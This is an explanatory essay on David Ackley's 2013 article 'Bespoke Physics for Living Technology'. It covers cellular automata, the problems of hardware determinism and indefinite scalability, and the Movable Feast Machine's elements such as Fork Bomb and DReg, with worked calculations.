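# David Ackley's "Bespoke Physics for Living Technology" and the design of artificial physics for computers

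## The article and the problem it addresses

In *Bespoke Physics for Living Technology* (2013), the computer scientist David Ackley argues that engineers can build technology with the useful properties of life without using natural chemistry. They can write digital "laws of physics" suited to what they want to build, and build on those instead. Ackley suggests that this might work as well as natural chemistry, or better, for a substantial range of purposes.

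Ackley bases his argument on a comparison of natural and artificial organisms. Even a simple natural organism has to coordinate billions of atoms to reproduce or to hold its internal conditions steady (homeostasis). An artificial organism inside a computer can consist of relatively few bits, and copying it is trivial. Ackley grants that the underlying computer is an enormous physical overhead, but people can program it and so choose its laws. He also proposes criteria for judging an artificial physics, describes a computer architecture that provides such a physics, and presents digital organisms that compete to reproduce while collaborating on a computation useful to someone outside the computer.

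### Living technology

The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Artificial Life* on living technology. Biology studies the life we know, while the field of artificial life studies "life as it could be", a phrase Stepney (2025) uses in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*. Researchers in the field work with new genes, unfamiliar chemistry, robots, and organisms that exist only inside a computer.

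Living technology is this research put to practical use. In *Introduction to Recent Developments in Living Technology*, the issue's editors, Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues (2013), define it most simply as technology that is alive. They add that it should be useful because it is lifelike, and that it should not be a simple variant of existing life. The second condition excludes a new breed of dairy cow, even though the cow is alive and useful. "Lifelike" is easy to satisfy, since the editors apply it to anything with one or more of life's characteristic properties. They acknowledge that people disagree about the nature of life, but they see rough agreement about the properties that typical living things share.

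According to Bedau, Hansen and colleagues (2010), in *Living Technology*, people coined the term "living technology" both for technology that is literally alive and for technology that is useful because it shares the fundamental properties of living systems. Ackley writes of "artificial living organisms", but the engineering case depends only on the second, weaker meaning, because a program that heals and copies itself has the same uses whether or not it counts as alive.

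Reviews of living technology differ on where software belongs. In a 2010 review, Bedau, McCaskill and Packard included artificial life software among their examples, along with evolvable hardware, self-reproducing robots and chemical protocells (simple artificial cells). They called living technology "secondary" when its core systems derive from other organisms and "primary" otherwise, which would make Ackley's proposal primary. A later review, *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead calls technology "first-order" if it is alive, including re-engineered organisms, and "second-order" if it uses living systems as components. Self-repairing software does not clearly fit either category unless one accepts that it is alive.

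The special issue contained seven scientific articles on advances in living technology and four on its social, ethical and political implications. Ackley's article is technical, and the problem it addresses begins with the computers people already have.

### The ordinary computer

Nearly all computers share one plan. A central processing unit, or CPU, carries out instructions one after another. A large random-access memory, or RAM, holds the program and its data, and nothing in it changes unless the processor changes it. (Present-day machines have several processors working at once, but each still follows this pattern.)

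The plan depends on a guarantee that Ackley calls hardware determinism. As Ackley (2016) defines it in *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, the hardware performs the rules of logic flawlessly for as long as the program runs, and if for any reason it cannot, the whole machine crashes immediately. Programmers constantly rely on this guarantee without thinking about it. A routine that sorts a list of names, for example, compares two names once and acts on the answer. Comparing them three times and taking a vote would seem absurd. Ackley remarks that people in universities and industry rarely mention this division of labour, let alone question it.

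Keeping digital hardware reliable takes a lot of engineering. It devotes a whole wire to carrying a single bit, and amplifiers throughout the circuitry push a weakening signal back to fully on or fully off before noise can corrupt it. The redundancy is all in the hardware, and programmers have spent decades removing it from the software. In slides for a 2011 talk, reproduced in High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine*, Ackley stated this arrangement as a commandment, "Hardware Shall Be Reliable; Software Shall Be Efficient," and called it computation's original sin.

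Ackley objects to the resulting fragility. An efficient program does each thing once and keeps one copy of each fact, so a single wrong bit in the wrong place can ruin the entire result. In *Robustness in computer science*, a lecture at the Santa Fe Institute, Ackley (2011) said, "Our computers are fragile by design." A living body, by contrast, constantly loses cells and replaces them. Engineers who want an ordinary computer to be this robust start at a disadvantage, because it is built on a guarantee to programmers that there will never be any damage to repair. Ackley's main objection to this guarantee is that it becomes harder to keep as machines grow.

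Ackley notes that the mathematician John von Neumann predicted in 1951 that something else would soon replace the guarantee of hardware determinism, but that it remained virtually unchallenged 65 years later. Engineers still call the processor-and-memory design the von Neumann architecture, but von Neumann also helped develop the alternative that Ackley's design most resembles.

### Cellular automata

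A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a finite number of states. In the classic version, every cell follows the same rule, which determines its next state from local information only, usually the states of the neighbouring cells. Von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam first studied such grids as a simple "mechanical" way to investigate how organisms reproduce themselves, as Fatès recounts in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014).

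People compare the rule to physics because it holds everywhere on the grid and nothing acts at a distance. A person who writes a new rule is in effect writing new laws of nature for a very small universe. Any larger object in that universe, such as a pattern that travels or copies itself, has to come out of many small local changes.

The second choice concerns time. In the original definition, all the cells update synchronously, which means they read their neighbours at the same instant and change at the same instant. In an asynchronous automaton, cells can update at different times. The smallest grid that shows the difference has two cells, one black and one white, and a rule by which each cell copies the colour of the other. If both update together, they keep swapping colours forever. If they update one at a time, the first to change copies its neighbour, so both cells are then the same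 colour and never change again.

Fatès describes two common ways of making the timing random. In fully asynchronous updating, exactly one cell, picked at random, applies the rule at each step. In the other scheme, every cell has a probability α of applying the rule at each step and otherwise stays as it is, so α = 1 is perfect synchrony. In the two-cell grid, the alternation ends the first time exactly one cell updates, which happens with probability 2α(1 − α) per step. At α = 0.9, when the cells are still nearly synchronous, this probability is 18%, and the alternation is more likely than not to end within four steps.

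Larger automata are sensitive to timing too. The best-known example is the Game of Life, in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. When Blok and Bergersen gave each cell a probability of updating, they found a critical value of that probability. On one side of it the grid settles into static patterns, and on the other it forms labyrinth-like patterns that never settle. Bersini and Detours had earlier seen a fully asynchronous version freeze, and took this as a sign that asynchrony has a stabilising effect. However, their grids were no larger than 20 by 20 cells, and Fatès reports that later work tied the effect to that small size. Results from testing an artificial physics on a small simulated grid may likewise not hold on a huge one.

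The designer of an artificial physics has to decide how time works as well as what the rule is. Perfect synchrony makes a system much simpler to describe and program, as Fatès notes, but it requires every cell to keep the same time. Researchers in parallel computing have looked for designs without a central clock, partly hoping to save energy and gain speed. Ackley also wants to avoid a shared clock because it is one of the things that stop a machine from growing without limit.

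Ackley's own architecture, the Movable Feast Machine, consists of small identical computers, each connected only to its neighbours. Together they behave as a cellular automaton that differs from the standard kind in being asynchronous and probabilistic. The second difference matters because, as Ackley observes, cellular automata typically assume deterministic execution. A standard automaton has local rules and no central processor, but it still relies on every cell to apply the rule correctly every time.

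### Ackley's earlier work

Ackley spent most of his career at the University of New Mexico and became an emeritus professor there in 2018. His early work was in machine learning and included a 1985 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Terry Sejnowski on the Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network. Around 1990, Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world whose creatures learned and evolved. The work that led most directly to the 2013 article began at about the same time.

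Ackley started ccr, a system for socialising over a network, at the research company Bellcore in 1989 and continued it in New Mexico from 1994. It had no central server. Each user ran a "world" on their own computer and could visit other users' worlds. Ackley describes the user as an omnipotent "god" at home and a "mortal" everywhere else. The system included a programming language for writing custom "laws of physics" for these worlds. Ackley (1997), in *ccr*, presented the system to artificial life researchers as a "network of worlds for research".

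The phrase about laws of physics thus predates the article by many years. Its significance is easy to overstate, because a god of ccr set the rules for a social space that ran on ordinary, deterministic computers. Ackley does say that lessons from ccr were "pivotal" for the later work on computer architecture, and he regrets that many of them never reached the literature.

Researchers in artificial life normally use computers to model living things. In *Real artificial life* (2000), Ackley instead proposed treating real computers and networks as a kind of living system and asking what biology could teach the people who design them. Computer viruses were the obvious example. Ackley wrote that a virus is as real as the files it infects, whatever one thinks about a simulated forest fire. In 1999, the Melissa virus reached more than 80,000 reported machines in under two weeks, clogging networks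 and disabling servers even though it carried no deliberately harmful code.

On this view, computers evolved backwards. Animals had bodies, senses and defences long before they had much of a brain, but engineers built the computer as a "pure mind", a single serial process in a protected room, with no way to sense or control its own hardware. Anyone who could reach the plug panel could control the Colossus machines that broke German codes in the Second World War, which was reasonable because the panel was inside Bletchley Park. Designers of shared mainframes later added passwords and protected memory. The makers of the 1981 IBM personal computer left these out, reasoning that a machine for one person needs no protection from other people, and viruses were soon spreading on floppy disks.

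Ackley used ccr to try out a more lifelike kind of caution. A ccr world accepts messages of at most 128 bytes from a stranger until the two have exchanged enough to establish identities and encrypt the channel. The limit then rises to one kilobyte, and to 100 kilobytes after a completed greeting. The world also rations bandwidth and processing time, even for trusted visitors. To test the rations, Ackley had one world flood another with 10-kilobyte strings of random numbers, about fifty times a second. Without rations, the second world grew past 200 megabytes and its processing rate collapsed. When the rations were on, it grew by less than 10 megabytes and kept its normal rate of twenty cycles a second.

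This was one simulated attack run twice, and an engineer with no interest in biology could have thought of rate limits. The demonstration is more useful for showing what Ackley worried about in 2000. Ccr guarded against users' mistakes, users' malice and bugs in the code, but not faulty hardware. The paper does hint at the later project in one sentence, where Ackley insists that a running program is "literally a physical entity" that takes up space and consumes energy. It ends with a large guess that a breakthrough in programming set off the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, and that computing might be on the edge of a similar explosion.

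### From 2009 to 2013

Ackley dates the start of the Movable Feast Machine project to 2009. Its first publication was *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability*, which Ackley and Cannon presented in May 2011 at a workshop on operating systems in Napa Valley, California. They proposed to give up synchronised clocks, easy long-distance communication and unique names for a machine's parts so that a computer could grow without limit. Akoush, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2011), in *Conference Reports*, record that Ackley won a laptop at the workshop for the "most outrageous opinion".

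Ackley and Williams followed with a longer treatment in October 2011, *Homeostatic Architectures for Robust Spatial Computing*, in which they argued that responsibility for reliability should move up from the hardware through the layers of software towards the users. With Cannon they expanded this into *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing*, which *The Computer Journal* published online in 2012 and in print in 2013. That paper presents the machine as a model of computing and includes simulation data on components such as self-healing wires. *Bespoke Physics for Living Technology* also appeared in 2013.

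The machine therefore came before the article, and by 2013 its design had been running in simulation for some time. The article makes the general case for designs of this kind to people who wanted living technology and might otherwise have looked to chemistry for it. Ackley already had a candidate when proposing criteria for a good artificial physics. Criteria drawn from practice may well be better than criteria drawn from theory alone, but the machine's success against them is weaker evidence for the design than it would be if someone else had chosen them.

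## The case for designing an artificial physics

In 2013, people who wanted to build living technology could already work in natural matter or write a simulated world for an ordinary computer. Ackley's proposal competes with both of these approaches, and there are good arguments for each.

### Natural matter

Organisms made of natural matter already exist, and they are tougher and more varied than anything engineers have built. Molecules in water also drift, collide and stick together on their own, whereas a computer has to calculate every step when it simulates them. Some chip designers want to use the same advantage by letting a circuit's natural behaviour carry out a calculation, instead of forcing the circuit to act as digital logic.

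An organism made of matter can also act directly on matter. A protocell might one day break down a pollutant or release a drug inside the body, while a program can only control a machine that does so.

*Evolution of Things* (2011) argues for taking evolution out of the computer. At the time, experimenters could fully design and manipulate an evolutionary process only in simulation, and the paper predicts that they will soon be able to do the same with physical bodies. In 2020, a team used software to design new organisms and then built them from living cells, although they still had to do some steps by hand. *Material-Based Intelligence* (Baulin, Füchslin and colleagues, 2025) discusses adaptive cognition embodied in self-organising physical substrates.

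### Simulated worlds

The best-known simulated worlds are Tierra, which Thomas Ray created, and Avida, which Adami and colleagues introduced in 1994. The organisms in both are short computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. Ray set out "to synthesize rather than simulate life", and counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning it can keep evolving structures that nobody designed. Ray's essay *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* describes the inside of a computer as effectively another universe, with the computer's logic as its physical laws.

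These worlds need no new hardware, and an experimenter can inspect every organism and rerun any history. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) accepts the goal of much larger artificial worlds but expects researchers to pursue it on existing parallel and distributed computers until computing technology changes fundamentally.

For an engineer, the weakness of simulated worlds is that the host computer does so much for the organisms. In an earlier system called Core War, programs could overwrite each other freely. Tierra and Avida prevent this with write protection, which *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* calls a critical design decision because it allowed evolution to continue for a long time. Write protection also left the programs relatively isolated from each other. The same paper points out that a living body has to keep resisting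 decay, but a digital organism faces no decay unless someone builds it into the digital physics. Organisms that never suffer damage are under no selection pressure to evolve self-repair, which is one of the main goals of living technology.

Scaling is another problem for Tierra and Avida. Williams compares them with cellular automata in *Self-Replicating Distributed Virtual Machines*. An instruction in Tierra or Avida can read or write anywhere in the program memory, so as the memory grows, the instruction can act over a greater distance and uses longer addresses. In a cellular automaton, the number of bits in each cell and the distance over which a cell can act stay the same however large the grid becomes.

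Ackley also complains that most artificial life models are "siloed" in their own computational universes, so a membrane that works in one model is of little use to someone working in another. A common virtual physics would let researchers combine their mechanisms, but Ackley admits that they are far from agreeing on what properties it should have.

### Ackley's argument

Ackley contrasts the billions of atoms in a cell with the few bits in a digital organism, but he acknowledges that this comparison leaves out the computer. A gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²² atoms. If a one-gram memory chip holds a billion bits and each organism takes up a thousand of them, the chip has room for a million organisms. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ atoms per organism, far more than the billions in a simple cell.

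The saving must therefore come from somewhere other than material. One source is design effort. The designer of a digital organism has to arrange a thousand bits, and chip manufacturers have already done the hard work of making silicon behave. They also did not need to know what the chip would be for. Ackley (2018), in *The Path to Best Effort*, attributes much of the economic power of programmable computers to this, because the makers can spread the cost of developing the hardware over many uses that people think of later. (The work is a mock history written from the year 2039, but its invented events begin in 2019.)

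The other source is control over the laws, which Ackley compares to tailoring a suit. A chemist has to accept the bonds and reaction rates that nature provides, but the designer of a digital physics can decide that copying an object takes one step, or that a certain kind of object never moves.

Ackley concludes only that this approach "might be as or more effective" for a range of purposes. That would be true even if it were only equally effective, or succeeded in only some applications. Sorting a stream of data is a plausible application because the input and output are already digital, but cleaning up an oil spill is not. For applications between these extremes, whether the approach is as effective depends on costs that the argument does not include. High Scalability reports the criticism that the Movable Feast Machine's hardware would be too expensive for cost-effective computation.

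A bigger problem is that the argument so far supports Tierra just as well. Tierra also has easy copying and invented laws, and it runs on computers people already own. To justify a new kind of machine, Ackley needs a reason to prefer some artificial laws over others.

### Indefinite scalability

Ackley's reason for designing an artificial physics is indefinite scalability. An architecture is indefinitely scalable if people can expand it to any size without fundamental re-engineering. Williams reads the 2013 article as making this a requirement for any bespoke physics. The owner of such a machine may run out of money, land, power or cooling, but must never reach a limit in the design. Ackley imagines "a machine from here to the horizon", built from identical small computers called tiles.

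Several familiar features of computers fail this test:

- **Unique addresses.** An address of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ places. A 32-bit machine runs out at about 4.3 billion, and a program that sorts numbers in its memory then needs redesigning. The internet's newer addresses have 128 bits, enough for more than 10³⁸ machines, and Ackley rejects those too. Parts of the machine have to refer to each other by relative position, such as "two sites to the left".
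- **A global clock.** Light travels about 10 centimetres during one tick of a 3-gigahertz clock, so no signal can cross a wider machine within a tick. Across a kilometre, light takes 3.3 microseconds, which would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks per second. Every enlargement would slow down the whole machine.
- **Fast links between distant parts.** Some parallel computers use a hypercube, a wiring pattern in which a message crosses a million processors in at most 20 hops and a billion in at most 30. If no link can exceed a fixed length, the space within reach of *k* hops grows only as *k*³, while the number of processors in the hypercube grows as 2ᵏ. The links eventually have to get longer, and longer links are slower.
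- **A single start-up moment.** People would use a machine of this kind long before they finished building it. New tiles would keep joining a computation that was already running, so no program could assume that everything began in a known state.

Natural physics has none of these features. Atoms have no serial numbers, and no influence travels faster than light. The test therefore favours an artificial physics that resembles the natural one in its broad structure, while leaving the designer free to choose the details. Ackley and Cannon chose among the designs that pass by putting ease of programming well ahead of theoretical simplicity and efficient hardware.

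Theorists have proved that an asynchronous cellular automaton can imitate any synchronous one, and a later result shows that it can do so with very little loss of speed. Williams cites both results as a reason to expect asynchronous automata to replace synchronous ones. Ackley objects that these constructions depend on hardware that never makes a mistake. On a machine that makes errors, a programmer cannot use them to recover the perfect synchrony that the ban on clocks rules out.

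An obvious objection is that nobody will ever connect 10³⁸ computers. Ackley answers that accepting a limit because it is large enough in practice would blur the principle, and that internal limits cause trouble long before anyone reaches them. For instance, a system of unique names needs an authority to assign them and is open to impostors who use someone else's. This is a reasonable defence of indefinite scalability as a discipline for designers, but it does not show that a machine with a very distant limit would be worse at any particular job.

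Dropping the forbidden features one at a time would achieve little. In the abstract for a Santa Fe Institute seminar, Ackley describes ordinary computers as deterministic, synchronous, centralised and bounded, and says these four assumptions "interlock to resist fundamental change". Programmers would find determinism the hardest to give up.

### Errors in a growing machine

Real hardware occasionally makes an error that it does not detect. If a machine has *N* units, runs for *T* hours, and each unit makes such errors at a rate of *r* per hour, the expected number of undetected errors is

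E = N × T × r.

The table gives the expected number for a run of 1,000 hours, using two invented error rates.

| Units | One error per billion unit-hours | One error per 100 billion unit-hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 |

If errors are independent, an expected number of 1 means a 63% chance of at least one error during the run. Hardware that is a hundred times more reliable allows a machine a hundred times larger with the same chance of error, but growth beyond that size raises the chance again. As Ackley puts it, engineers can make a computation as reliable as they like if they know its maximum size in advance, but they cannot do this for a machine that keeps growing.

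The largest machines already have a version of this problem. Supercomputer operators have sometimes rerun large computations and gotten different outputs, which Ackley attributes to undetected hardware errors.

The equation counts errors but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A thousand wrong bits could ruin a billion-unit computation if every later step depends on them, or barely affect it if each error stays in one place and is soon overwritten. Ackley wants software that makes the second outcome normal.

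### Von Neumann's majority voting

Engineers can also build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In his 2011 lecture, Ackley presented von Neumann's 1952 method for this. Each signal travels on three lines, and a component called a majority organ outputs the value that at least two of them carry.

Suppose each line is wrong with probability η, and the majority organ itself fails with probability ε. The vote goes wrong if two lines are wrong together. There are three possible pairs, and each pair is wrong with probability η², so the chance of a bad vote is at most 3η². Adding the organ's own failures gives a total of at most ε + 3η². Voting therefore improves the signal if

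ε + 3η² < η.

This means ε must be less than η − 3η², which has a maximum of 1/12, at η = 1/6. By this estimate, which slightly overstates the errors, the majority organ must fail less than about 8% of the time.

If an organ fails 1% of the time and its input lines are wrong 5% of the time, one round of voting reduces the error to about 1.75%, and a second reduces it to about 1.09%. With further rounds, the error settles near 1.03%. It can never fall below 1%, because the organ that produces the final output fails 1% of the time. Von Neumann got around this by treating the majority of several lines as the answer instead of relying on a single output line.

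Extra copies can make errors much rarer. Suppose the voting is perfect and each copy of a unit is wrong once in a thousand times. With three copies, the error rate falls to about 3 in a million. Nine copies, voting in two layers, bring it to about 3 in 100 billion, and 27 copies, voting in three, bring it to about 2 in 10²¹. An engineer could keep a much larger computer reliable by tripling the number of copies once or twice, so voting is a serious objection to the claim that reliability cannot keep up with size.

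Whether adding copies answers Ackley depends on who adds them. Suppose a manufacturer sells tiles with nine copies of everything, and the owner later expands the machine beyond the size that nine copies can protect. The owner must then replace or rebuild every old tile, which is the re-engineering that indefinite scalability rules out. Starting with 27 copies raises the limit, perhaps beyond the size of any machine that anyone will ever build, but doesn't remove it. That could be enough for someone who wants a very large, reliable computer, but not for someone who accepts Ackley's principle.

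Software could also add copies as the machine grows, without anyone changing the tiles. This is close to Ackley's recommendation that programmers use redundancy throughout their software. The remaining disagreement is that von Neumann's method tries to hide errors from programmers, while Ackley wants programmers to allow for some errors in every program.

The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. If a dip in the power supply spoils all three copies once in 10,000 times, the error rate stays at about 1 in 10,000 however many more copies share that supply. Ackley makes this point in an imaginary argument with a defender of efficient software, who demands to know the pattern of errors before designing a remedy. Ackley replies that best-effort hardware may fail in any way, so no such pattern is available. This is a fair warning about voting, but it also applies to Ackley's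 programs, because any program that repairs itself needs some of its parts to survive, and no program can survive every possible failure.

### Determinism and attackers

Ackley's other argument against determinism is that it gives attackers "utter predictability". An attacker who finds a sequence of inputs that breaks into one deterministic computer can expect the same sequence to work on every identical machine.

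Ackley had worked on this problem since the 1990s. In 1997, he, Stephanie Forrest and Anil Somayaji were among the first to propose randomising programs to make them more secure. Operating systems now commonly place parts of a program at random positions in memory, so that an attacker cannot know in advance where to find them. Ackley recalls that people were hard to persuade at first, because every suggested change reduced efficiency at least slightly.

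This history is good evidence that unpredictability helps defenders, but weaker evidence for abandoning hardware determinism, because ordinary deterministic computers can randomize memory positions. *The Path to Best Effort* says that hardware determinism makes computer security impossible. Its most concrete reason is that, on a shared machine, changing a single bit can give a user complete control. A machine without a central processor would have no such bit for the whole system, but attackers might still find a weakness that every tile shares. Ackley's 2016 paper more modestly compares the benefits of robust software to those of sanitation, which improves public health without curing every disease.

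### Measuring a physics

Two designs can both be indefinitely scalable and still differ greatly in performance. In the 2011 lecture, Ackley proposed three ways to compare them.

**Peak computational density** is a tile's peak speed divided by its mass, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per milligram. Ackley called one MIPS per milligram a "stross", after the science fiction writer Charles Stross. Ellis's *morning computer making the moon compute* quotes a passage from Stross's novel *Accelerando* in which a character wants to turn the solar system into computers and judges matter by its "MIPS per milligram". A 20-gram tile that runs at 100 MIPS has a density of 100 MIPS ÷ 20,000 mg = 0.005 stross, or 5 millistross.

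Ackley estimated this figure for three devices. The HP-65, a programmable pocket calculator, came to 10 nanostross. The Illuminato X Machina, a tile sold briefly in 2009, came to 4.4 millistross, and the XMOS XK1 board to 26 millistross. The XK1 is about six times as dense as the Illuminato and 2.6 million times as dense as the calculator, but would still need to improve almost fortyfold to reach one stross.

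**Peak communications velocity** is the distance between neighbouring tiles divided by the time a bit takes to travel between them. If the tiles are 5 centimetres apart and a bit takes 10 microseconds, the velocity is 5,000 metres per second. This is the artificial world's speed of light, which in this example is 60,000 times slower than the real one.

**Average event rate** is the average number of events per second at each site. A site is one cell of the grid, and an event is one application of the rules around a site. A tile that performs 100,000 events per second on 1,000 sites has a rate of 100. At that rate, a process that needs 1,000 events at each site would take ten seconds.

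The 2013 article also proposed several metrics, and Ackley later called the average event rate the best known of them. The later definition specifies a grid large enough for effects at the edges and between tiles to average out. A tile tested alone never waits for a neighbour, so it could score much better than a large machine would.

Each of these numbers can be misleading. A designer could raise the event rate tenfold by giving each tile a tenth as many sites, without making the hardware any faster. A single event may also do far more in one physics than in another. Density accounts for mass but not energy, even though Ackley expects power and cooling to be among the limits on a large machine. All three metrics compare one computing medium with another, so they cannot be used to tell whether a digital organism is "as or more effective" than a chemical one. Testing that would require giving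 both the same job and comparing the results.

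## How the Movable Feast Machine puts the idea into practice

Ackley's own artificial physics is the Movable Feast Machine. Its space is a two-dimensional grid of sites, and each site is either empty or holds one atom. An atom is a short string of bits. Some of the bits give the atom's type, which Ackley calls its element, and the others can hold data, such as a number. A programmer writes a short program for each element, and every atom of that element follows it as its law of behaviour.

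Ackley and colleagues compare the machine to an "object-oriented" cellular automaton. In object-oriented programming, a programmer defines a class of objects and their behavior, and the running program creates as many objects of that class as it needs. An element corresponds to a class and an atom to an object.

The hardware is a set of tiles. Each tile holds the same control program in its permanent memory and its own patch of the grid in its working memory. The patches join into a single large space.

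In a conventional computer, each region of the hardware has a fixed function, such as processing data, storing it or carrying signals. In the Movable Feast Machine, "movable bit patterns" perform these functions instead, according to the 2011 proposal as quoted by High Scalability. A wire, for example, is a pattern of atoms that carries data and can move from one tile to another.

### One event at a time

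Everything that happens in this world happens in events. Ackley describes how a tile carries them out:

1. The tile picks one of its own sites at random. If the site is empty, there is nothing to do.
2. If the site holds an atom, the tile works out the event window, the small neighbourhood that the atom can read and change. Neighbouring tiles keep copies of the sites near their shared edges. If the event might affect any of these copies, the tile must first obtain a lock, and it may have to race a neighbour for it.
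3. The tile reads the type bits of the atom at the centre and runs that element's program.
4. The program can change, move, create or erase atoms anywhere in the window.
5. The tile writes the result back to the grid, updates its neighbours' copies and releases the lock.

Many events can run at once, as long as their windows do not overlap. Events far from a tile's edge need no lock. If a window reaches four sites in each direction, a neighbouring tile needs copies of the four rows nearest the shared edge, and any event centred within eight rows of that edge could change those rows. On a tile of 40 by 40 sites, 64% of events would need a lock, compared with 29% on a tile of 100 by 100. Larger tiles therefore spend less time communicating, but the same processor serves more sites, so each site gets fewer events per second.

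Tiles keep their copies consistent only on a best-effort basis. If a link fails partway through an update, two tiles may hold different contents for the same site, and the elements have to tolerate the mismatch.

Because the tiles share no clock, Ackley measures time in average events per site, or AEPS. This is the total number of events divided by the number of sites, so five million events on a grid of 10,000 sites make 500 AEPS. Individual sites can be well ahead of or behind this average. If the choice of site is purely random, about 37% of sites will have had no event after 1 AEPS, while after 100 AEPS most will have had between 90 and 110. A programmer can therefore predict roughly how often something will happen over a long period, but cannot rely on two atoms taking turns.

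### Laws written as programs

Designers of cellular automata often define the rule with a lookup table, which lists the next state for every possible neighbourhood. The Game of Life needs 2⁹ = 512 entries, because a cell's next state depends on nine cells that are each alive or dead. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton has 29 states per cell and a neighbourhood of five cells, so its full table has 29⁵ entries, or about 20.5 million.

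An event window in the Movable Feast Machine contains thousands of bits. Even for a window of 1,000 bits, a table with an entry for every possible state would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program avoids this because it can ignore most of the window. The rule "If the site to the left is empty, move there" takes a line or two of code, but a table would need a separate entry for every arrangement of all the other sites.

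During an event, the element's program can be ordinary sequential code. It can treat the window as passive memory, because nothing else is supposed to change the window until the event ends. Given the same window and random numbers, the program does the same thing each time. The machine as a whole is still unpredictable, because which site comes next and which tile wins a lock depend on chance.

Between an atom's events, other atoms may change anything around it, so its program can't assume that a neighbour will still be there at the next event. The program can store information only inside the window, either in the atom's own few bits or in other atoms nearby.

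The machine thus keeps a little of the hardware determinism that Ackley objects to, but only for the length of one event. An error during that event can directly damage only one window, but the damage can spread in later events. For example, if the error changed an atom's type bits to those of a destructive element, the atom would start following that element's program.

A forum post by DonHopkins points out that a standard cellular automaton rule changes only the cell at the centre of the neighbourhood, while an event in the Movable Feast Machine can change every site in the window. This makes it much easier to build things that move. Under a standard rule, moving a particle takes two updates, one to empty the old cell and one to fill the new one. If the cells update at different times, something else may happen in between, and the particle can disappear or end up in both places. In the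 Movable Feast Machine, a single event moves the particle by swapping the contents of the two sites.

### The Fork Bomb

One of Ackley's examples is an element called Fork Bomb. The name comes from a kind of program that keeps launching copies of itself until an ordinary computer runs out of capacity. The element's entire behaviour is one line of ulam, the programming language for the machine:

`ew[1] = ew[0];`

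Here `ew` is the event window, `ew[0]` is its central site and `ew[1]` is an adjacent site. The line copies the central atom into the adjacent site. A setting in the element's description makes `ew[1]` a randomly chosen neighbour at each event, so the copies spread in all directions.

The program never checks the adjacent site before copying, so the new copy overwrites whatever is there. A lone Fork Bomb makes its first copy after about 1 AEPS. Atoms in the middle of the colony soon have only other Fork Bombs to overwrite, so only the atoms at the edge enlarge the colony. Its width grows at a roughly steady rate, and its area grows roughly with the square of the time, until it has filled the grid and erased everything else.

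Copying is trivial in the Movable Feast Machine, as Ackley's article argues. But while Tierra and Avida had write protection, its basic rules let one atom erase another, so programmers have to build any protection out of elements.

A designer could choose stricter laws. Williams (2015), in *Programs as Polypeptides*, describes a virtual world in which nothing can create or destroy the basic objects, so total mass stays constant. Heavier objects also drift more slowly. A Fork Bomb would be impossible there, because anything that reproduces has to find the parts for its copy.

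Williams sees a trade-off between complex laws and complex organisms in an artificial world. The Fork Bomb is an extreme case, since the law does all the copying and the atom contains no description of itself. Williams would rather have simple laws and complex organisms, and demonstrates a "computational ribosome" that assembles programs by following a template. The programs consist of only 42 types of part, which drift until the ribosome uses them. By this standard, the Fork Bomb's one-line reproduction is a much smaller achievement than a cell's, because the programmer built the difficult work into the law.

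The Movable Feast Machine can also support more complex organisms. In the 2011 lecture, Ackley presented "base chains", linked atoms that each carry 16 bits of data. One element copies a chain, and another runs the chain's data as a program. An organism built this way carries its own instructions, so a copying error could change its behaviour without anyone writing a new element.

### A population that regulates itself

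Most useful populations have to grow without taking over the grid. Ackley's 2011 lecture included an element called DReg ("dynamic regulator") for this purpose. It works with a filler element called Stem, which only drifts at random. At each event, a DReg checks one randomly chosen neighbouring site, follows the rules below, and then drifts as well.

| What the DReg finds | What it may do | Chance |
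|---|---|---:|
| An empty site | Create a DReg there | 1 in 1,000 |
| An empty site where it has not created a DReg | Create a Stem there | 1 in 200 |
| Another DReg | Erase it | 1 in 10 |
| Any other atom | Erase it | 1 in 100 |

Ackley asked the audience what would happen if the grid started with a single DReg. The rough answer here is calculated from the rules and is not a result Ackley reported. It assumes that the atoms are well mixed, so that a DReg's neighbour is effectively a random site on the grid. The fractions of sites that are empty, hold a Stem and hold a DReg are *e*, *s* and *d*, respectively.

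The number of DRegs is steady when they create new DRegs as often as they erase old ones:

e × 1/1,000 = d × 1/10, so d = 0.01e.

The number of Stems is steady when

e × 999/1,000 × 1/200 = s × 1/100, so s = 0.4995e.

The three fractions must add up to 1, which gives

e + 0.4995e + 0.01e = 1, so e = 1/1.5095 ≈ 0.662.

The grid therefore settles at about 66% empty sites, 33% Stems and 0.7% DRegs. On 10,000 sites, that is about 3,300 Stems and 66 DRegs.

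If an accident erases half the Stems, the DRegs come across more empty sites and fewer Stems, so they create Stems faster than they erase them until the balance returns. If there are too many Stems, the opposite happens. No part of the machine counts the population or stores a target.

The process is very slow. With DRegs on only 0.7% of sites, a DReg examines any given site about once every 150 AEPS. A Stem survives 100 examinations on average, so it lasts about 15,000 AEPS. This slowness is useful because a programmer can ignore DRegs except when thinking about the long term, as Ackley noted when he later used them to control the number of sorting atoms in a machine that sorts data. More generally, Ackley recommends giving processes very different speeds, so that someone studying one process can treat slower ones as constant and assume that faster ones have already settled.

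The well-mixed assumption is only approximate, because a new DReg appears next to its parent, which is more likely than a distant DReg to erase it. The real share of DRegs is therefore probably somewhat below 0.7%.

A DReg can't erase itself, so the rules in the table can never wipe out the last one. Hardware failures or other elements could erase it, and nothing would then replace it. DRegs couldn't stop a Fork Bomb from spreading, because a Fork Bomb overwrites a neighbour at every event, while a DReg erases only one in a hundred of the Fork Bombs it examines.

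### Before and after the 2013 article

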